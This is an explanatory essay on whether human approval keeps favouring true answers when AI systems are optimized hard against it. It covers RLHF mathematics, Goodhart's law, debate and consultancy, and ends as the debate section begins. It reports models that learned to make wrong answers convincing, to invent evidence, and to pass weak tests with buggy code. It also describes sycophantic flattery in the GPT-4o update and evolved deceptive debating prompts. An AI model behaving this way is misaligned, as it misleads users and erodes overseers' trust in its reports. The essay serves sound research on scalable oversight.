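# What a partial truth advantage implies for optimizing against human approval

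## Approval, correctness and the truth advantage

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on human approval. People judge a system's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they approve of more common. The method relies on judges approving good answers more readily than bad ones. On questions of fact, they do so only in part, since some true claims win approval slightly more often than false ones and others do not. Researchers disagree about what happens to this partial advantage when developers optimize a system strongly for the single answer people approve of most, and about whether a rival who can contest the answer changes the outcome.

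A rater may have little time to check whether a model's evidence supports its answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave each rater three minutes with a question, a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), two possible answers, and a language model's argument for one of them. The raters were experienced readers who earned $3 for a right verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, and they typically used all the time they had. One sample question asks what drawback the author of an article sees in the current role of emotion in politics. The model picks the option that emotion lets people, especially men, avoid confronting their anxieties, and cites Trump's angry voters, Brexit, and a party leader who wept during her conference speech. She does weep in the article's opening lines, but whether this supports the answer is harder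 to tell, especially in three minutes.

The answer's correctness and its approval differ here. An answer is correct if it is true (or, for a task, if it works) by a standard that does not depend on the rater. In this case, three to five readers without a time limit had settled the right option beforehand. An answer is approved if the rater, who has three minutes, puts more than 50% confidence in it. Training uses approval because establishing correctness for every answer would take too much work.

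### From verdicts to training

The usual route from verdicts to a trained system has several steps, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out for statisticians. Developers start with a language model that has already learned to imitate answers written by people. They show raters two of its answers to the same question and ask which is better, since comparing answers is much easier than writing a perfect one. From many such comparisons they fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score r and so predicts what raters would prefer. The standard formula is

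P(rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

When two answers have equal scores, raters are equally likely to prefer either one. Raters prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time when it leads by one point, and about 88% of the time when it leads by two.

This formula has no term for truth. Liu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another answers Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and recommends checking a recent source. The user prefers the second answer, which is more up to date but also longer, more polite and more careful in tone. The data records only that preference, so the reward model has to learn from thousands of other comparisons which of these qualities led to it.

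In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Developers normally subtract a penalty for straying too far from the starting model, so that training maximizes

average score − τ × KL divergence

where the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the probabilities of the new model's answers have moved from those of the old one. With a large τ the model stays close to home. With a small one it can go a long way in search of a higher score, including to kinds of answer that no rater ever saw.

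Best-of-n is a simpler procedure that applies the same pressure without any training. The system draws n answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest approval score. With n = 1 there is no selection, and as n grows the winning score tends to rise. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used best-of-n with up to 16 drafts to make models more persuasive to a judge, meaning the person or system that gives the verdict.

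For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the human rater and reward model with an automatic checker that compares the final answer with a key or runs the program against tests. Checkers also make mistakes, and much of the mathematics of mistaken approval comes from studies of them. That mathematics applies to human raters with some caution, because a person, unlike a unit test, can be persuaded.

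### Where approval comes from

For a given judge, type of question and way of producing answers, let a be the share of answers that are correct, p_t the share of correct answers that the judge approves, and p_f the share of incorrect answers that the judge approves (the false positive rate). The truth advantage is p_t − p_f.

Correct answers contribute a·p_t to total approval, and incorrect ones, which make up the remaining 1 − a, contribute (1 − a)·p_f. Expected approval A is therefore

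A = a·p_t + (1 − a)·p_f

or, after regrouping,

A = p_f + a·(p_t − p_f)

If the two approval rates stay fixed while a changes, the slope is

dA/da = p_t − p_f

Approval rises with the share of correct answers at a rate equal to the truth advantage. If the judge approves 70% of correct answers and 60% of incorrect ones, the truth advantage is ten percentage points, and a system that raises its share of correct answers by ten percentage points gains one percentage point of approval.

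*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same relation for faulty checkers of computer programs. It writes the slope as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which statisticians call Youden's index. In the paper's model of training, incorrect answers die out when the index is positive and take over when it is negative. When it is zero, the system drifts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, finds that the same factor scales the training signal, provided the judge's errors depend only on whether the answer is correct.

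This condition matters a great deal, because a is not the only quantity on the right-hand side that training can change. For small changes,

ΔA ≈ (p_t − p_f)·Δa + a·Δp_t + (1 − a)·Δp_f

Approval rises if the system is right more often. It also rises if the system explains its correct answers better, which raises p_t and which nobody need regret. And it rises if the wrong answers become more convincing while a stands still. Some invented figures show how the sums work out:

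| | a | p_t | p_f | Approval A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 70% | 60% | 65% |
| More answers correct | 60% | 70% | 60% | 66% |
| Wrong answers slightly more convincing | 50% | 70% | 62% | 66% |
| Fewer answers correct, wrong ones much more convincing | 45% | 70% | 66% | 67.8% |

A two-point rise in the false positive rate raises approval here as much as a ten-point rise in correctness. The last row is the most troubling because correctness has fallen, yet approval has risen more than in any other row and the truth advantage is still positive at four points. A developer who looked only at approval would choose this system. One who also checked whether the judge still preferred true answers to false ones might choose it too, since the judge still does.

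The weights in the formula add a further difficulty. Changes in p_f are weighted by 1 − a, the share of answers that are wrong, so making errors more persuasive raises approval most on questions the system usually gets wrong, and these will often be hard for the judge as well. Each increase in p_f also shrinks p_t − p_f, and with it the approval gained by being right. The identity does not show how much effort it takes to raise accuracy or to make errors more persuasive.

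### What makes an advantage partial

A truth advantage can be partial simply because it is small. If p_t − p_f is two percentage points, raising correctness by ten points raises approval by 0.2 points, and a slightly more confident tone could easily raise it more.

The truth advantage can also depend on conditions, such as how sure people feel of their own answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked students two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then had a language model argue by text message for an assigned answer. They measured how often students who had first chosen the other answer switched to the model's. In the opening conversation, on questions where students had felt sure of themselves, they switched 84% of the time when the model argued for the truth and 57% when it argued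 for a falsehood. On the questions where they had felt least sure, the rates in the first experiment were 76% for true claims and 82% for false ones, a difference well within chance. When students saw only a hint with no argument, 25% followed it if it was true and 32% if it was false.

The type of adviser may also have mattered. In a later experiment by the same researchers, human advisers persuaded 65% of people of true answers and 33% of false ones, compared with 78% and 63% for a language model, but the sample was too small to establish that the two gaps differ. The 27-point gap in the opening conversations is also tentative, because it comes from an exploratory analysis. A third experiment found only 65% against 59% at the same stage, though it showed a large gap over its first four conversations combined. Changing one's mind during a chat also differs somewhat from approving a finished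 answer. Still, these results are hard to explain as a single fixed preference for truth that people apply to every question.

Lastly, the truth advantage can vary across questions, and an average hides this. Suppose that judges favour the truth by 30 points on half of all questions and favour a popular error by 10 points on the other half. The average advantage is 10 points, but a system that learns to treat the two halves differently will gain the most approval by giving the popular error on the second half. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a milder real case from programming. The tests separated right from wrong programs on average, and training did not make errors spread. Yet close to half of the reward that leaked through the weak tests went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on tasks that the researchers could identify in advance.

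### Ordinary answers and optimized ones

All these figures describe answers produced without training against the judges in question. The rates p_t and p_f depend on both the judge and how the answers are produced, which training changes. Rad and colleagues note that both rates may drift during training, and that the sign of their difference gives the direction only for the moment.

Liu and colleagues explain why the drift is likely to be unfavourable. An answer's score is its real quality plus some error. Across ordinary answers, these errors may roughly cancel, which would make the reward model look accurate in tests. But optimization selects answers with high scores, and an answer can score high because its error is large and positive. The reward model therefore needs to be accurate on the answers that optimization selects, which may have been rare or absent in the data developers used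 to fit it.

How a judge's errors affect training depends on what kind of errors they are. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning down, because the system can do nothing to cause them. If an error follows from some feature of the answer, the system can learn to produce that feature, and training may then stall or collapse even if the error was rare at first. Language models acting as judges, for example, have approved answers that consisted of a single colon. For human judges, Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people let flawed answers through when the answers are assertive, flattering or long.

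One automatic judge that Gupta and Joshi discuss accepted 32% of incorrect answers from a weak model and 83% from a strong one. This compares models of different ability, so it is only indirect evidence about how training changes the rate. According to the review, nobody has directly measured how far figures from fixed sets of answers understate the errors that a system in training could exploit. For human raters, at least one study has measured the effect of training directly. Wen and colleagues found that the false positive rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% after RLHF, while correctness barely changed.

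### One adviser or two

The rater with three minutes heard only one side, an arrangement researchers call consultancy. In the version Khan and colleagues use, a single model argues for an answer assigned to it, and the judge can question the model. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, and the judge does not know when.

In debate, two systems argue before the judge. Either they defend opposite answers, or one proposes an answer and the other attacks it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people assessed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy, even when they already held strong views.

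There are roughly three views on what strong optimization does to a partial truth advantage. Optimists think a modest advantage is enough, because as long as p_t stays above p_f, every round of training favours correct answers and the judge's mistakes mainly slow training down. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) states this position in its title. Pessimists think p_t will not stay above p_f by any useful margin, because a system that searches hard enough for approval will find the wrong answers that raters cannot tell from right ones. Advocates of debate think both views may be correct about different setups. They argue that truth keeps its advantage under strong optimization only where a rival can respond, because refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) offers preliminary support for this last claim.

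## The case that a modest advantage is enough

Optimists argue that repetition compounds a small advantage. Suppose a developer draws many answers from a model, keeps the ones raters approve, trains the model to reproduce that mix, and starts again. Each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by p_t / p_f, the approval rate for correct answers divided by the rate for incorrect ones. If raters approve 70% of correct answers and 60% of incorrect ones, the factor is 7/6. A model that starts out right half the time is right 82% of the time after ten rounds and 99% after thirty. With approval rates of 52% and 50%, it still reaches 98% after a hundred rounds.

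Rad and colleagues prove a version of this for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method in which the model answers each question several times and each answer earns credit for beating the group's average. If w is the share of wrong answers, it changes over time as

dw/dt = −η · (p_t − p_f)/σ · w²(1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Here η, σ and the last factor are all positive, which is why only the sign of the truth advantage matters in the end. Its size affects the speed: with an advantage of 50 points, training needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect judge. When the researchers corrupted the rewards of a small model that was learning to write Python, its accuracy on new problems rose or fell as the sign predicted.

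The proof assumes that the model gets a question right at least occasionally, because this kind of training can only reinforce answers the model already produces. It also assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of approval. If raters like one particular falsehood better than the truth, that falsehood can become more common even while the average falsehood disappears.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* measures how much error training can tolerate in practice. The researchers trained a model on short Python problems and, with a set probability, inverted the test results for a whole batch of its answers. Inverting them 20% of the time leaves a truth advantage of 60 points. Up to that level, the model's average score on other problems stayed within one percentage point of the 89.0% it reached with clean tests, though at 20% the confidence interval includes a loss of nearly three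 points. At 30% noise, an advantage of 40 points, the average score fell by two points. At 40% noise, the share of problems the model solved in a single attempt fell from 81% to 76%, even though the advantage was still 20 points, twice that of the 70-and-60 example. By Rad and colleagues' equation, longer training should make up the difference, but nobody trained the model long enough to test this.

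This noise was also random and fresh each time, so the model had no consistent error to exploit. When the researchers replaced the tests with a language model that guessed whether each program would pass, the best score was 87.1% with a larger judge and 70.4% with a smaller one, compared with 90.0% with real tests. The model being trained started at 48.7%, so the smaller judge still produced about half the improvement that real tests did. These were single runs, and the two judges differed in more than their error rates.

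### Why argument might favour the truth

The same arithmetic would favor falsehood if p_f exceeded p_t, so optimists need a reason to expect p_t to be larger. Scott Alexander's 2017 Slate Star Codex essay on political persuasion, *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, offers one. Alexander calls violence, rhetoric and documentaries symmetric weapons because they work equally well for either side. A health agency can film a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man whose cancer came from asbestos and whom tobacco-funded research saved. People who rely on such weapons win about half the time, by luck. Alexander considers logical argument asymmetric because, under good conditions, the side that is right has stronger evidence. Argument is slow and reaches few people, but its small effects consistently favor the truth and so can accumulate.

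The essay gives more support to the claim that truth has an advantage than to the claim that the advantage lasts. A system that trains on approval can also use the symmetric weapons, which Alexander thinks are easier to use and work on almost anybody. He hopes for progress through an audience that gradually gets better at telling truth from falsehood, whereas in RLHF the speaker improves and the raters stay much the same. In his follow-up, *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2019), Alexander also questions whether the advantage always favors truth, asking if there are issues on which rational debate inherently leads people astray.

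### One policy for every question

Even if raters sometimes prefer a falsehood, training may not produce a system that tells it, because training adjusts a single model on thousands of questions. A habit such as rereading the passage before answering, or checking a sum, raises approval a little wherever raters lean toward the truth. A false but convincing account of what one author thinks about emotion in politics raises approval on only one question, and the system has to invent a new falsehood for the next article.

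It also has to know where a falsehood will pay. Suppose again that judges favour the truth by 30 points on half of all questions and a popular error by 10 points on the other half. Giving the popular error gains 10 points of approval if the system has identified the kind of question correctly and costs 30 if it has not. If q is the probability that judges prefer the error, the expected gain is

10q − 30(1 − q)

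which is positive only when q is above 75%. A system that is less sure than this earns more approval by telling the truth, even on some questions where the error would have won.

Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, makes much the same forecast about the language models of the time. He expects them to be fairly bad at predicting when the wrong answer is easier to defend, which would make honesty the best strategy on most questions. But this forecast is about models that predict human judgment poorly, and training on approval gives a model a lot of practice at predicting it.

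There is some experimental support for the idea that what wins arguments also carries over to new questions. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, left the weights of their models alone and evolved the instructions they gave them. They began with 35 short prompts in seven styles, among them rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. Two copies of a model read an article and defended opposite answers to a question about it, each following one of the prompts, and a judge from the same family of models decided from the transcript alone. After each of 20 generations the weaker half of the prompts in each style dropped out and a model wrote variations on the survivors. (One style, deliberately inept, worked the other way round as a control.)

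The experiment used two standards of success. Under the persuasion standard, a prompt did well if it won debates, whether or not it was defending the right answer. Under the truth standard, prompts competed in pairs, and a pair did well if its debate led the judge to the right answer. The researchers then measured how much accuracy dropped between the questions used for evolution and new ones. With the smallest model and only three questions, accuracy dropped by 11.7 percentage points under the truth standard and rose by 2.3 under the persuasion standard. Accuracy held up better under the persuasion standard in ten of the twelve combinations of model size and number of questions. The exceptions were the 32-billion-parameter model with 100 questions and the 72-billion-parameter model with five. With 100 questions, no drop exceeded 2.8 points.

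Reedi and colleagues suggest that a debater who has to persuade must produce reasons, which carry over to new questions, whereas a system asked for correct answers can memorize them. That may be so, but a small drop in accuracy on new questions doesn't mean that accuracy is high. The truth standard often gave better results on the original questions, so it had more accuracy to lose, although persuasion frequently matched or beat it on the new ones. The judges were all language models, and the training sets had only three or five questions. More importantly for the optimists, every prompt had to defend right and wrong answers equally often. No debater could win by choosing the right answer, so the experiment cannot show that a system seeking approval would choose it.

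In one of Reedi and colleagues' runs, with the smallest model and 100 questions, the deceptive prompts overtook the rational ones in the last two generations. The evolved deceptive prompts printed in the paper instruct the debater to pose as the leading authority on the topic and to claim a broad consensus. These instructions can be applied to any question, partly because the researchers had asked for prompts that would work on many topics. A debater may still need to tailor each lie to its question, but it can reuse the manner that makes lies believable. Reedi and colleagues advise against optimizing for persuasion alone, since it can encourage deception.

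### What pooling raters does

A small truth advantage in each rater can become a large one in a group. Suppose 101 raters vote independently on a question with two options, and each is right 55% of the time. On average, 55.55 of them vote for the right answer, with a standard deviation of about 5. A majority takes 51 votes, which is about one standard deviation below that average, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. The truth advantage therefore grows from 10 percentage points for a single rater (55% against 45%) to about 68 for the group (84% against 16%).

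If each rater is right 45% of the time, the same calculation gives the majority only about a 16% chance of being right. Pooling amplifies any tendency the raters share, including a tendency to be wrong.

An average above 50% can conceal questions that most raters get wrong. If raters are right 65% of the time on half the questions and 45% on the other half, their average is again 55%. The majority of 101 raters is then almost always right on the first half but wrong about 84% of the time on the second, for an overall accuracy of about 58%. Someone who knew only the raters' average would have expected the majority to be right 84% of the time. On the second half, rewarding a system by majority vote would also create a much stronger incentive to give the popular wrong answer than rewarding it by a single rater's judgment.

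Adding raters also helps less when their errors are correlated. If the votes of any two raters have a correlation of just 0.1, the usual variance formula makes 101 votes equivalent to about nine independent ones, and nine independent raters who are each right 55% of the time produce a correct majority only about 62% of the time. Slate Star Codex illustrates the favourable case with a thousand trustworthy people who stand in different parts of a hurricane and average their readings, so that the stray gusts cancel out. Raters who read the same polished argument under the same time limit tend to make much the same errors, and averaging does not remove those.

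Developers seldom hold votes of this size, but fitting one reward model to many raters' comparisons has a similar effect. The standard formula converts a 55–45 preference for the correct answer into a score difference of 0.2 points. If training includes a KL penalty of weight τ, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of a correct answer by e^(0.2/τ). With τ = 0.05, this factor is about 55, which raises a model that is right half the time to 98% accuracy. If raters instead prefer the wrong answer 55–45, the same training lowers the model's accuracy to 2%.

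### Advisers who choose their own answer

Experiments with a single adviser often seem to count against the view that a modest truth advantage is enough. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the researchers told an AI adviser which side to take on claims about COVID-19, and about half the time it was the false one. People judged the claims correctly 61.4% of the time before consulting the adviser and 60.0% afterwards, which makes the advice seem worthless if we ignore how the sides were assigned.

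In the study, judges ended up agreeing with the adviser in about 84% of the 218 sessions where it argued for the truth, and in about 63% of the 230 where it argued for a falsehood. That is a truth advantage of about 21 points, even though the advice did not improve accuracy overall. An adviser that aimed only for agreement and had to use one policy for all claims would have done best to tell the truth, and judges would then have been right about 84% of the time.

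This is the optimists' best reply to such experiments, and *Open consultancy* develops it into a proposal. Roger would let the adviser choose which answer to defend and train it to be as convincing as possible. If it knows how convincing it can make each side, it will choose the correct answer exactly when that answer is the more convincing one. It can also work through a long calculation before choosing. An adviser with an assigned answer has little reason to do this, since half the time the calculation would undermine its case. Roger points out that ordinary RLHF looks a lot like this arrangement, because a chatbot normally chooses its own answer instead of being assigned one.

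Roger also disputes a common reading of the results of Khan and colleagues. As they selected more persuasive arguments from a lone adviser, the gap in win rates between correct and incorrect answers narrowed, but he expects it to widen in log odds. Suppose, with invented figures, that the win rate rises from 90% to 98% for correct answers and from 80% to 95% for incorrect ones. The gap shrinks from ten points to three, but the odds ratio rises from 2.25 to about 2.6. Whether this helps depends on how the developer turns verdicts into rewards. If approval earns one and rejection zero, the expected reward for a correct answer exceeds that for an incorrect one by only 0.03, down from 0.10.

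Letting the model choose its side also has a drawback, because training can change what it chooses. When the falsehood is more convincing, an adviser assigned a side at random defends it half the time, while a perfectly trained adviser that can choose defends it every time. A commenter on *Open consultancy* doubts that such questions are rare when nobody argues back, and claims they can write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational. A judge who saw only one of these arguments might accept it, even if it was the false one.

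In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) let advisers choose which answer to argue for, but did not train them to be convincing. In a comment on the forum post about the paper, Roger says his main question is whether a model's best strategy would still be to argue for the side it believes after such training. He adds that testing this would probably require fine-tuning. The RLHF experiment by Wen and colleagues comes close to that test, since their model chose its own answer and was trained on approval. It learned to make its wrong answers more convincing but hardly became more accurate.

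## The case that strong optimization removes the advantage

Pessimists can accept the optimists' arithmetic and still reject the conclusion, because they distrust the numbers that go into it. Suppose researchers find that raters approve 70% of correct answers and 60% of incorrect ones. They measured this on ordinary answers, and strong optimization may find wrong answers unlike any in the study. Because optimization selects for answers that raters approve, raters might approve these wrong answers much more than 60% of the time.

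*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when this reverses the effect of training. The paper is about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but its mathematics applies to any unwanted trait. Ideal training with a KL penalty of weight τ multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/τ), where r is the answer's score, and then rescales the results to add up to one. When the penalty is heavy, whichever kind of answer, right or wrong, has the higher average score becomes more common. As the penalty gets lighter, the few highest-scoring answers matter more, and they can reverse which kind becomes more common.

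One change to the optimists' example, in which raters prefer the correct answer 55–45, reverses the result under strong optimization. Half of the starting model's answers are correct and score 1 point, and nearly all the rest are ordinary errors that score 0.8. But one answer in a thousand is an error that scores 2, so raters would prefer it to a correct answer 73% of the time. The average gap between right and wrong answers is almost the same as in the original example. Training with τ = 0.3 raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 64%. With τ = 0.1, the share falls to 2%. With τ = 0.05, only about one answer in a million is correct, compared with 98% in the original example.

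This can happen only if the starting model occasionally produces the popular error. Shapira and colleagues point out that optimization only amplifies a bias in the reward, and that it has little effect when the starting model is already confident of the truth. This is less reassuring when the penalty is very light. At τ = 0.05, even an error that began as one answer in a hundred million would end up almost ten times as common as the truth. Developers can keep τ large, and Liu and colleagues say the penalty is meant to keep the model from straying too far, since it may then exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving. But a heavy penalty protects the truth by preventing strong optimization, so it gives no reason to think the advantage would survive strong optimization.

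### Four ways for approval and truth to part

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional kind, in which the highest score owes something to a lucky error, is the mildest. Suppose that an answer's quality and its luck with the rater are independent, follow normal distributions and vary equally. An answer that scores four points above average is then only two points better on average, and a rater in a generous mood may have supplied the other two. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. Still, the winning answer is better than average, and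 a developer who knows how noisy the raters are can discount its score, which is why *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest form to beat. (It gets much worse if a few errors are enormous: according to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), the link between score and quality can then turn negative among the top scores.)

Sometimes the relationship between approval and truth holds for ordinary answers but breaks down for extreme ones. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of failure extremal, and compare it to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. A rater with three minutes has a similar limit. If an argument is one paragraph long, the rater can check its main quotation against the passage, and false arguments will fail this check more often than true ones. With twelve paragraphs and thirty quotations, the rater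 has to rely on a general impression. An experiment with one-paragraph arguments would find a substantial truth advantage but would not show that it disappears at twelve paragraphs. *Embedded Agency* describes the change as sharp, and therefore harder to anticipate than the regressional kind.

Knowing the answer to a question tends to make people both correct and confident, so a rater who trusts confident people will often be right. Training on approval can produce the confident tone without the knowledge, and the tone is then no longer a sign of knowledge. This is causal divergence, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of systems that optimize hard against a reward model, illustrates with answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, but making an answer longer does not make it informative.

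Adversarial divergence involves a second party with aims of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, which may not be true, of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras and kill them. The breeders were responding to the reward, not acting out of hostility to the officials, and a system trained on approval is in much the same position. If it can predict which claims a rater will look up, it can get those right and make its errors elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) excludes adversarial divergence on the grounds that the models it studied were not powerful enough for such strategies, and warns that its results may stop holding once models are.

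The optimists' calculations can hold despite considerable regressional error, because it makes raters less discerning without making them prefer falsehoods. The other three mechanisms can reduce the truth advantage to zero or below. They also get worse as the search gets stronger, so a developer who tests the raters before training may find nothing wrong.

### Training a model on approval

Wen and colleagues tested this on people in 2024, using two small models with 7 billion parameters each. Llama-2-7B answered questions about long passages from QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset, and argued for each answer. Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote programs for APPS, a set of difficult coding problems with an average of 34 tests each.

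During training, the researchers used substitutes for live raters. For the reading questions, they tried two reward models, one fitted to people's untimed judgments of arguments about such passages and the other to general preferences from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, they observed that raters typically try a program on two or three simple inputs, so they rewarded the model if its program passed the two easiest tests. Results from this crude rule correlated with a rater's verdicts almost as well as a second rater's verdicts did (0.59 versus 0.63).

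After training, 35 readers and 10 students with Python experience judged answers to 250 questions per task from the model before and after training, without knowing which was which. The readers had three minutes for each answer. The programmers had ten, and could run the code and write their own tests. Correctness had hardly improved on either task, but the raters' verdicts changed a great deal:

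| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a shift towards harder questions cannot explain the rise. After training, the raters in the first column were wrong more than half the time. If half of all answers are correct, as guessing between two options would give, the truth advantage is one minus twice the error rate. On that assumption, it fell from about 14 points to minus 17 with the task-specific reward, and from about 18 points to 4 with the general one. In the first case, training on approval turned a real preference for truth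 into a preference for error, as the pessimists predict.

The raters' comments and tests suggest how this happened. Both the trained and untrained reading models made up evidence, but the untrained model's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to its answer, while raters found the trained model's, such as invented statistics, more convincing. In programming, the untrained model's faulty programs usually failed the first test a rater wrote. The trained model's faulty programs could pass all three to five of a rater's tests, even though these tests were newly written. One such program passed every test the rater tried but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's attempt at the same problem. The trained model's code was also harder to read, so raters relied more on testing.

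Carelessness does not seem to explain the higher error rates. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for 71% of readers under one reward and 76% under the other, and for 90% of programmers. With only ten programmers, though, the last result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

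In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the same models for true correctness instead and had people judge 160 of the questions. Correctness rose this time. The false positive rate went up much less than it had under the substitute rewards, which suggests that the reward was at fault, not reinforcement learning itself. Approval rose only slightly or even fell, so a developer who went by approval would have chosen the wrong model. On the reading questions, approval did not keep up with correctness because the reward did not encourage good explanations, and raters who saw a right answer with a poor argument tended to say they were unsure.

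The programming result is also a problem for the theorem that optimists rely on. A correct program passes all the official tests, so it always passed the two easiest, while many incorrect programs failed them. The truth advantage under the training reward was therefore positive at the start, and by the theorem correctness should have risen. But the theorem's assumption that all wrong answers are equally likely to win approval does not hold here. A program that handled only the two easy cases earned as much as a correct one, and a small model presumably finds such programs much more easily.

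### Whether the experiment was fair

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) cast serious doubt on the reading half of the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code cut each passage off after a few hundred tokens, when the average passage has about 5,000. They had another language model compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked enough information to settle the question. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, without any of the passage, so it could do little more than reward whatever sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with this setup, the reward rose and correctness slipped, as in the original. But their models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

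They then repaired the version with the general reward. They gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward went up. When they brought back the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the pattern of rising reward and falling correctness did not return. The original result therefore seems to have also depended partly on the older model or its prompts.

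Wen and colleagues have answered that they left the information out deliberately, because a hurried person cannot check a long passage either and they wanted a reward with the same weakness. That is reasonable to study, but it is far from the standard training that the paper claimed to test, and the shortened passages withheld information from the model as well as its judge. Few developers would ask a model to answer questions about a text it has not seen. The control experiment is slightly hard for the critics to explain, since rewarding correctness did raise it. If that run used the same shortened passages, the model had some way to tell right options from wrong ones, and the reward models failed to encourage its use.

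The reading result still supports a narrower claim, that when a model has almost no way to become more accurate, training on approval can still raise approval by making errors more convincing. Pessimists will reply that the questions for which people most need an AI system's help are often like this, because neither the raters nor the reward model can check the answer. Optimists can point to the repaired experiment, in which a small model became considerably more accurate when trained on an imperfect reward. But the false positive rate can rise along with accuracy, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, so nobody knows whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong had become more persuasive.

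The programming half holds up better. The software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that raters found hard to follow. The critics did not rerun this experiment, but they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. Wen and colleagues also did not vary the raters' skill or time, so an expert given an afternoon might have caught most of the bugs. A stronger model might have solved more of the problems correctly, though it might equally have made its mistakes harder to find.

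### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues agree that, in theory, training on human feedback clearly gives systems an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in products that companies trained on user feedback.

OpenAI's update of GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, on 24 and 25 April 2025 is a prominent example. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Its early assessment was that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term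 feedback and describes the resulting answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

Before release, automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to go with the users' judgment. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April. This is close to what the pessimists describe, since approval went up while the product got worse, and the measurements OpenAI relied on could not detect the decline.

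The OpenAI case is weaker evidence about truth. A thumbs-up means that someone liked a reply, whereas Wen and colleagues paid their readers more for correct verdicts. Many of the conversations that worried OpenAI were about personal matters, where there may be no correct answer. OpenAI's account includes no figures on whether the new version made more factual errors, and because the company changed several things at once, it could not be certain how much the new reward contributed.

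Flattery and falsehood overlap when the user is mistaken. In the experiments of Shapira and colleagues, reward models scored agreement with a user's false belief above correction on a nontrivial fraction of prompts, and this gap predicted which way optimization would move the model. A system that learns to validate people will therefore validate some of their errors, and this may be harder to notice than exaggerated praise. OpenAI could see within two days of the full release that something was wrong, partly because exaggerated praise is easy to recognize once enough people see it. Readers have much less reason to complain about a false answer that comes with a convincing quotation.

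## The case that truth needs a rival who can answer back

In the cases that worry pessimists most, nobody contradicted the system. The readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment saw one argument for one answer, and people who used GPT-4o in April 2025 heard only from GPT-4o. Advocates of debate think this lack of opposition was the problem. They accept that a system trained on approval will learn to make its errors convincing, but they expect a second system, rewarded for exposing those errors, to improve along with it.

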